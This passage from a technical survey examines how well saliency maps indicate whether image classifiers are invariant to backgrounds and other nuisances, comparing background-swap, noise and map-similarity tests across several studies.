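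On photographs of 200 kinds of bird, both methods improved the maps. The localisation score, which measures how often a box around the bright area matches the true box, rose from 0.584 with ordinary training to 0.715 with the gate and 0.769 with CAM-BCE. Accuracy stayed at about 75% with the gate and fell to 73.7% with CAM-BCE. On chest X-rays with signs of pneumonia, energy in box rose from 0.189 to 0.379 with the gate and 0.568 with CAM-BCE, while the AUC barely changed from 0.985.

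The largest improvement in localisation was an artefact. With Swin-T, a vision transformer, the gate raised the localisation score on the birds from 0.280 to 0.896. Liang and colleagues then recomputed the maps treating the gate's weights as constants, so that no gradient passed through the gate. The predictions were identical, but the score dropped to 0.256. The earlier maps had mostly shown the gate, with which they had a correlation of 0.91. For ResNet-50, the same check changed the score only from 0.715 to 0.712, so in that model the features had actually changed.

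### Pets with a planted background

In an appendix, Liang and colleagues built a version of the Oxford-IIIT Pet photographs in which the animal's species was correlated with the background during training. They took the animals and backgrounds from separate sets of images so that a background could not contain traces of its original animal. They trained one network with the gate and another with CAM-BCE, then measured the maps and predictions of each.

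| | Gate | CAM-BCE |
|---|---|---|
| Energy in box | 0.348 | 0.615 |
| Localisation score | 0.235 | 0.503 |
| Predictions changed by a background swap | 74% | 74% |

On a balanced test that showed only the animals, both networks had accuracy between 0.50 and 0.52, which is about chance. So neither network could classify images from the animal alone, although both had trained with marks showing where it was.

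Liang and colleagues describe both sets of maps as strongly concentrated on the animal, but this is hard to judge because they report neither a network with ordinary training on the same pictures nor the chance level. The nearest comparison is ordinary training on the unaltered Pet photographs, where the energy inside the animal's outline was 0.677. Both figures in the table are lower, though the pictures differ. If the animals covered a third of the picture on average, the chance level would be 0.33, almost the same as the gate network's score. A reviewer who saw that two thirds of a map lay outside the animal might well have been suspicious.

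Comparing the two networks is more useful because it needs no outside baseline. CAM-BCE put far more of its map on the animal than the gate did, but swapping the background changed its predictions just as often as the gate's. Someone who chose between the two by their maps would have picked CAM-BCE and gained no protection from the shortcut.

This is a single controlled test, reported in one paragraph of an appendix. It had no untreated network for comparison, so it can't show whether the marked regions reduced reliance on the background, increased it or had no effect. Its result does agree with the chest X-ray study by Viviano and colleagues, in which the method with some of the best maps had an AUC no better than chance.

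### How background information ends up on the animal

Both methods control where the evidence sits in the last feature map, but each position there can draw on a large part of the picture. Take a network with two positions in its last layer, one over the animal and one over the background. Let a be 1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. Let g be 1 for the kind of background that went with dogs in training and −1 for the other kind. The layer holds

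- over the animal: a + 2g
- over the background: 0

The network outputs "dog" if the sum is positive. Its Grad-CAM map lies wholly on the animal, so energy in box is 1. But 2g always outweighs a, so the background determines every output, and swapping in the other kind of background always changes the output.

This toy network would pass the test with animals alone, because with no background g is 0 and the sum is a, which always gives the right answer. The networks of Liang and colleagues failed that test, which suggests that they had learned even less about the animals than the toy network. But the blank surroundings may have caused the failure, since a network that gave the same answer to every picture without a background would also score exactly 0.50. The swap is better evidence because the training pictures were presumably composites too, so the swapped pictures looked much like them.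 Nobody has checked whether the real networks moved background information onto the animal in this way.

### Noise on the object and noise on the background

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) compared saliency maps with a direct test for a wide range of models in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*. They built RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with the object outlined in each. They kept each pretrained network fixed and trained a new last layer on the ten classes. Every model then scored above 90%.

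For each test picture, they added random noise either to the object only or to the background only, at seven strengths. Let a_fg be the accuracy with noise on the object (the foreground), a_bg the accuracy with noise on the background, and ā the average of the two. The relative foreground sensitivity is

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 min(ā, 1 − ā))

The RFS runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does. The denominator is the largest gap possible between the two accuracies, given their average. Suppose one model scores 90% with noise on the background and 70% with noise on the object. Its average is 80%, so the gap could be at most 40 points (100% and 60%), and the RFS is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. A model that scores 60% and 40% has the same gap of 20 points, but its gap could have been 100 points, so its RFS is 0.2. Without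 this correction, a model that resists noise in general would seem less sensitive to the object than it is.

ResNets with adversarial training had the lowest RFS. Adversarial training slightly alters each picture in whatever way most increases the error. It is meant to make models robust, so the result surprised Moayeri and colleagues. SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching two altered copies of a picture, had the next lowest RFS. CLIP's training also lowered the RFS of both ResNets and vision transformers compared with ordinary training. As the noise got stronger, the RFS of transformers rose, while that of ResNets stayed about the same. The class also mattered a lot, and for ships and birds, noise on the background often did more harm than noise on the object.

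Adding equal noise to every pixel puts more total noise in a larger region. Moayeri and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the same total noise in both regions, and the trends were nearly identical.

### Where the maps and the noise disagreed

Moayeri and colleagues also computed Grad-CAM maps, kept the pixels that scored at least half of the maximum, and measured their IoU with the object's outline. The average IoU was similar across groups of models, despite the large gaps in RFS. The adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS, but their maps matched the object well by several measures of overlap. Standard vision transformers had high RFS for every class, but their maps generally matched the object less well. Ranking these models by their maps would therefore have misidentified the ones that depended most on the object.

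Some of this disagreement may come from Grad-CAM, the only saliency method tested. The transformers' maps were much patchier than the ResNets', which would lower their IoU whichever parts of the image the model used. The comparison between ordinary and adversarially trained ResNets does not have this problem, because both have the same architecture.

The maps were more helpful when Moayeri and colleagues compared classes instead of models. They sorted the images by how much brighter the map was on the object than on the background, and looked at the lowest-ranked ones. The maps highlighted water around ships, and twigs and bird feeders around birds. Both classes had low RFS, so here the maps suggested which parts of the background the models might be using. The noise test can't do that because it treats the background as one region.

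### What an edit can establish

A swap changes the background but not the animal, so it directly measures how much the prediction relies on the background. If the prediction changes for even one picture, and the change isn't caused by flaws in the edit, the predictor is not invariant to the background in the pairwise sense. If the prediction never changes over many pictures, that is good evidence of invariance to the backgrounds tested. A saliency map of a single picture supports neither conclusion, because it is computed with only one background.

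Adding noise to a region tests whether the model can manage without it, and the toy network shows how much the result can differ from that of a swap. Suppose the background and animal match in 95% of the test pictures, and strong noise destroys all the information in a region. With noise on the background, only a is left, and accuracy is 100%. With noise on the animal, only 2g is left, and accuracy is 95%. The average is 97.5%, so the RFS is 0.05/0.05 = 1, the highest possible value. Yet this network follows the background whenever the two disagree. To find this kind of shortcut, a tester has to put the object and background in conflict, as a swap does.

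Liang and colleagues also ran a noise test on the bird photographs with no planted shortcut. When they strongly corrupted the background, accuracy was 72.0% for the gate network and 71.1% for ordinary training, a difference well within the variation between runs. When they corrupted the bird, accuracy was 2.1% and 4.8% respectively. These results are consistent with the gate network depending slightly more on the bird, but they would have been a poor basis for predicting the pet results.

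### Pictures unlike any in training

The main weakness of every such test is that the edited pictures may be unlike anything the model has seen. A pasted animal can have hard edges, the wrong lighting or an odd size, and photographs don't normally show a sharp ship against static. If the prediction changes, the model may be reacting to the editing rather than to the new background.

Moayeri and colleagues replaced the whole background with grey and found that accuracy fell most for the adversarially trained ResNets and SimCLR. They then trained a new last layer on the grey-background pictures, and only the transformers reached high accuracy. For the other models, then, the problem was not just that the last layer hadn't been trained on such pictures. But the earlier layers stayed fixed and hadn't been trained on them either, so the experiment doesn't show whether those layers needed the background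 to recognise the object or just handled large areas of grey badly.

A control edit helps separate the effect of the background's content from the effect of the editing. The tester can paste each animal onto a different background of the same kind, using the same tools, and count how many predictions change. Suppose that swapping in the other kind of background changes 74% of predictions. If a same-kind swap changes 10%, most of the effect comes from what the background shows. If it changes 60%, most of the effect probably comes from the cutting and pasting, and the 74% is weak evidence of a shortcut.

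## Comparing one saliency map with another

A tester who has swapped a background or changed the lighting can also compare the saliency maps for the two versions of the picture. This check needs no mask, and researchers sometimes treat a close match as a sign of invariance. For example, *FOCUS* (2026) introduces a method for recognising categories across photographs, paintings and sketches, and compares the model's attention maps between these styles. The divergence between maps for a photograph and a painting was 0.143 with a new module and 0.274 with an alternative. The researchers take the lower value to mean that the model locates objects in a more domain-invariant way. That may be true, but two maps can also match or differ for reasons unrelated to invariance.

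### From two maps to one number

The comparison usually goes as follows.

1. Compute a map for the picture and one for its altered copy, with the same saliency method and for the same class.
2. Align the maps. If the copy is a mirror image, flip its map back.
3. Rescale both maps to run from 0 to 1.
4. Keep the cells above a cut-off in each map, and compute the IoU of the two regions. Alternatively, skip the cut-off and compute the correlation between the two sets of scores.

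The fourth step can decide the result. Here are two small maps, after alignment and rescaling.

```
      Before                    After
0.0  0.3  0.3  0.0       0.0  0.3  0.3  0.0
0.3  1.0  0.4  0.3       0.3  0.4  1.0  0.3
0.0  0.3  0.3  0.0       0.0  0.3  0.3  0.0
```

With a cut-off of 0.2, both maps keep the same eight cells, so the IoU is 1. With a cut-off of 0.5, each map keeps only its brightest cell, and the IoU is 0. A second network's map might keep its brightest cell in place while five cells of 0.3 move to five new positions. Its IoU would be 1/11, or about 0.09, at the lower cut-off and 1 at the higher one. So the first network looks more stable than the second at 0.2 but less stable at 0.5.

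Some scores need no cut-off. One is correlation, which is 0.57 for the two maps in the grid. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia, 2026) uses a soft IoU, Σ min(aᵢ, bᵢ) / Σ max(aᵢ, bᵢ), which gives 2.6/3.8, or 0.68. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) treats each map as a probability distribution and uses a measure based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The divergence between the maps in the grid is 0.06, which makes them look nearly identical even though the peak has moved.

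There is no standard cut-off. *Winsor-CAM* (2025) rejects a fixed value such as 0.5 and uses Otsu's method, which separates each map's scores into a high and a low group. Others keep a fixed percentage of the pixels. Karagoz and colleagues varied that percentage from 1 to 100 when comparing maps with masks, and found that IoU was moderately sensitive to it, especially for diffuse maps. They also ranked combinations of saliency method and mask type twice, once with hard scores, which use a cut-off, and once with soft scores, which don't. The rank correlation between the two was 0.67 on simple shapes but −0.17 on chest CT scans. They recommend reporting how much a result changes with the cut-off.

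An advantage of keeping a fixed percentage of pixels is that the chance level is known. *CHEM* (2025) gives it as (100 − q)/(100 + q) when each map keeps the pixels above its q-th percentile, which is equivalent to the earlier formula p/(2 − p). With a fixed cut-off, the chance level depends on how spread out the maps are. For example, it is 0.67 if each region covers 80% of the picture. Maps of centred objects will usually overlap more than chance anyway, so a better baseline is the similarity between one picture's map and the altered maps of *other* pictures, as in the test of representations.

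Comparing two saliency maps does not require drawing a mask, but it does require a copy of the input in which only the nuisance differs, which is harder to make than a mask.

### Three chest X-ray networks before and after fine-tuning

*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026), an ICML position paper, studies how the choice of saliency method affects the result. Elangovan and Ting trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes: normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity. They trained only the last layer for the first ten passes through the data, then the whole network. They compared maps from the eighth pass with maps from the nineteenth, when all three networks had an AUC above 0.99.

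To keep changes in correctness from affecting the comparison, they used only the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks classified correctly both times. They computed maps with Grad-CAM++ and with LayerCAM, which weights each activation by its own gradient, and set the cut-off at 0.2.

| Network | LayerCAM: IoU | LayerCAM: correlation | Grad-CAM++: IoU | Grad-CAM++: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
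| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.220 | 0.643 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.368 | 0.690 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.403 | 0.383 | 0.506 |

Measured by IoU, InceptionV3 had the most stable maps with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 had the most stable with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that stability depends on the combination of network and saliency method, so any claim that a network's explanations are stable should name the method.

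Their table also shows that the choice of similarity score matters at least as much as the choice of method. With either method, correlation and IoU rank the three networks in opposite orders. One possible reason is the low cut-off of 0.2. If InceptionV3's LayerCAM maps exceeded it almost everywhere, their IoU would be high whatever the pattern within the regions above it. Two unrelated regions that each covered seven eighths of a picture would have an IoU of about 0.78. The paper reports neither the areas of the regions nor the IoU expected by chance, so this is a guess. IoU also falls when a bright region grows or shrinks around the same centre. With Grad-CAM++, ResNet50V2's maps changed more in spread than the other networks' maps did, which may explain part of its low IoU.

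InceptionV3's lead with LayerCAM also depends heavily on how the classes are weighted. Elangovan and Ting gave rare classes more weight, so tuberculosis had over half the weight in each average, despite making up only 4.2% of the test images. DenseNet201 had the higher IoU for normal and COVID-19 images. An appendix reports InceptionV3's lead as 0.019 instead of 0.078, and the class averages also give a lead of about 0.019 if every image counts equally. There is better evidence that the saliency method affects InceptionV3's IoU, which on COVID-19 images was 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++.

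The experiment changed the network but kept the X-rays the same, so it provides no evidence about invariance to a hospital or scanner. However, comparing maps across hospitals has the same measurement problem. It uses the same methods, scores and cut-offs, so a ranking of two networks could reverse there too. Changing the image also adds another reason for the maps to differ.

### Whether one saliency method is enough

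One of three objections that Elangovan and Ting answer is that a single method is enough if it suits the network and the task. They reply that practitioners have no agreed way to match methods to networks, and that InceptionV3 appeared stable under one method but not under another. They overlook cases where there is a proof in favour of a method, as there is for HiResCAM on networks with a single layer after the last convolution. But such a proof applies to one map at a time and doesn't settle how to compare two.

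These maps changed considerably on images that the networks classified correctly both times, so a changed map is weak evidence that a prediction is about to fail. For someone testing invariance, this supports the objection that unstable maps are harmless as long as predictions stay accurate. The reply to that objection is that clinicians and regulators want explanations they can trust, and maps that move between regions undermine that trust.

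The last objection is that saliency methods measure different things, so disagreement between them is normal and even informative. Elangovan and Ting largely accept this, and argue that a result from one method therefore can't support a general claim. They want papers to report at least two methods with different mathematical foundations. Their own two methods are closely related and use the same feature maps, so DenseNet201's similar scores (0.699 and 0.690) might partly reflect similar saliency maps. Adding occlusion or integrated gradients would make the test stronger.

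### Maps from equally good networks

Comparing maps between two models also requires a baseline for how much maps differ when the models have no relevant differences. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) measured this by training InceptionV3 twice on the same chest X-rays, starting from different random weights. The structural similarity (SSIM) between the two networks' SmoothGrad maps was 0.18 on one dataset and 0.27 on another. For XRAI, a method that scores whole regions, it was 0.64 and 0.84.

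In the study with the planted hospital tag, SmoothGrad maps from a shortcut model and a normal model had a similarity of 0.33 to 0.41 on ordinary pictures. The figures above suggest that maps from two networks trained on the same data can be even less alike. This is only weak evidence, because the images and networks were different, but it gives little reason to treat values of 0.33 to 0.41 as signs of a shortcut.

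Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, trained ten versions of each of six pretrained networks to predict how authentic people find AI-generated pictures. Saliency maps from versions of the same network were mostly similar, but maps from different networks generally agreed only weakly, even when the networks predicted the ratings about equally well. The researchers trained only the final layers, so some of the agreement between versions of the same network comes from the features they share.

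### Maps that should stay and maps that should change

In the chest X-ray study, InceptionV3 improved the most during fine-tuning. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.767 to 0.965. Yet its LayerCAM maps had the highest IoU. This could mean the network kept using the same regions, or that the maps did not respond to a large change in the network.

Daroya, Sun and Maji, in *COSE*, a benchmark from 2023, therefore make two demands of a saliency method. The first is consistency, the average SSIM between maps when the picture changes but the predicted class does not. The changes include blur, brightness, contrast, rotation and flips, and the researchers undo any movement before comparing. The second is sensitivity, the average of 1 − SSIM when the predicted class does change, either because of the altered picture or because one map comes from an earlier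 stage of training. The benchmark combines them as

COSE = 2 × consistency × sensitivity / (consistency + sensitivity)

A method that gave every pixel the same score, for every picture and network, would have perfect consistency but a sensitivity of 0, so its COSE would also be 0. Random noise would also have a COSE near 0, because its maps always change. The constant gradient map of "object only", from the two-pixel example, is consistent but not sensitive, since it stays the same even when a change in brightness reverses the prediction.

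Daroya and colleagues tested seven saliency methods on eight models and five datasets. Grad-CAM scored highest in 65% of the settings and averaged 64.7% overall, compared with 61.3% for integrated gradients and 54.6% for Grad-CAM++. All seven methods scored higher on average with transformers than with convolutional networks. Grad-CAM did poorly on photographs of 200 bird species, scoring only 44.0% with a ResNet-50. The researchers suggest that its bright areas are too large to reflect the small differences between species. Large, coarse areas would also help explain why its maps were the most consistent.

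These percentages should also be compared with a chance level. Suppose a method's maps are equally similar whether or not the prediction changes, with an average similarity of s. Consistency is then s and sensitivity is 1 − s, so COSE is 2s(1 − s), which reaches 50% when s is 0.5. An average of 54.6% is therefore not far above what a method could score without distinguishing the two cases. Even a higher score could have another cause, because stronger edits change more predictions and also alter the maps more.

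Daroya and colleagues also reason in the opposite direction from someone testing invariance. They first establish that the prediction has stayed the same, then use the maps to judge the saliency method. A tester who infers invariance from similar maps has to assume the saliency method is good, which is what the benchmark is meant to measure.

### The Explanation Reliability Index

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, measure only the first of these properties. They take the average distance Δ between an explanation and its versions after small changes, and define the Explanation Reliability Index as

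ERI = 1 / (1 + Δ)

The index is 1 for an explanation that never changes. It has five versions, one each for noise in the input, redundant features, successive stages of training, shifts in the data and steps in a time series.

The version for shifts in the data comes closest to comparing hospitals, but it compares only the *average* explanation in each domain. Suppose every map at one hospital covers both lungs evenly, while at another hospital half the maps cover only the left lung and half cover only the right. The averages are identical, so the index is 1, although no map at the second hospital looks like one at the first. The main experiments test the other four versions, mostly on brain recordings, motion sensors and electricity demand.

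In one of those experiments, Sengupta and colleagues used each explanation to choose the most important features, then measured how much of the variation in the outcome those features explained. A constant explanation scored a perfect 1.00 on the time-series index, but the features it chose explained none of the variation. The features chosen by gradient × input explained 87%, although that method scored only 0.21. The researchers call reliability necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. Their figures cast doubt on "necessary", since the most useful explanation in that comparison was also the least stable.

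They also tested integrated gradients on a ResNet-18 that classified small photographs. The index was 0.992 under added noise and 0.987 between stages of training. The maps mainly highlighted edges, so an edge detector would probably score well on this index too. They caution that a reliable explanation may still miss the meaningful features.

### Portraits across a century

Holzinger and Colletti (2026) do change the data in *Drift Happens*. They trained networks to tell male from female portraits in American high-school yearbooks from 1905 to 2013. They trained each network on all portraits up to a certain year and tested it on later years, in which hairstyles, clothing and image quality had changed.

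A large convolutional network had about 92.8% accuracy on portraits from its latest training period and lost 13.7 points on later ones. A small fully connected network, whose architecture doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours, started at 69.3% and lost 7.1 points. The researchers also averaged the gradient maps of portraits from later years. When they extended the training data from 1950 to 1970, the large convolutional network's maps changed from a diffuse scatter over the cheeks and mouth to two compact spots at the eyes. A large fully connected network's maps covered the whole frame, including the background, with both training sets.

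Holzinger and Colletti argue that the convolutional networks depend on precise, local details, which are the first to lose their meaning as portraits change. If so, networks with tightly focused maps would be more exposed to drift, though a reviewer might expect the opposite when a map lies neatly on the face.

The accuracy figures support this only in absolute terms. Relative to guessing, which gives about 50%, the convolutional network lost 32% of its advantage, while the small fully connected network lost 37%. The convolutional network also remained far more accurate on later portraits, at about 79%. The link with the maps is weaker still. The study shows maps for three networks but does not measure their focus or test whether the eyes are what changed. Holzinger and Colletti acknowledge that they have not isolated the cues responsible and that the networks differ in size as well as design.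 The result is best read as a counterexample to the idea that focused maps guarantee robustness, not as evidence that focus causes drift.

### What a stable or changed map can mean

When two maps match or differ, at least four explanations are open, and each calls for a different check.

| Source | Why the maps might match | Why they might differ | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | It uses the same regions in both pictures | It has switched to other regions | Compare the predictions and representations |
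| Saliency method | Its maps are coarse, or follow edges | It amplifies noise, or multiplies by pixel values | Repeat with an unrelated method and with random weights |
| Threshold | A low cut-off keeps most of the picture | A high cut-off keeps only a few cells | Vary the cut-off, and report the chance level each time |
| Image | Both versions show one centred object | The edit has hidden or distorted the object | Compare with maps of other pictures and with a control edit |

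Only the first explanation concerns invariance, and even there matching maps are not enough to establish it, as the tint classifier showed. The check in the first row is more informative than comparing maps. If the prediction changes and the map does not, the predictor is not invariant to that change. If the representation stays the same and the map changes, the difference comes from how the saliency method responds to the picture, and it doesn't count against the representation's invariance for that pair.
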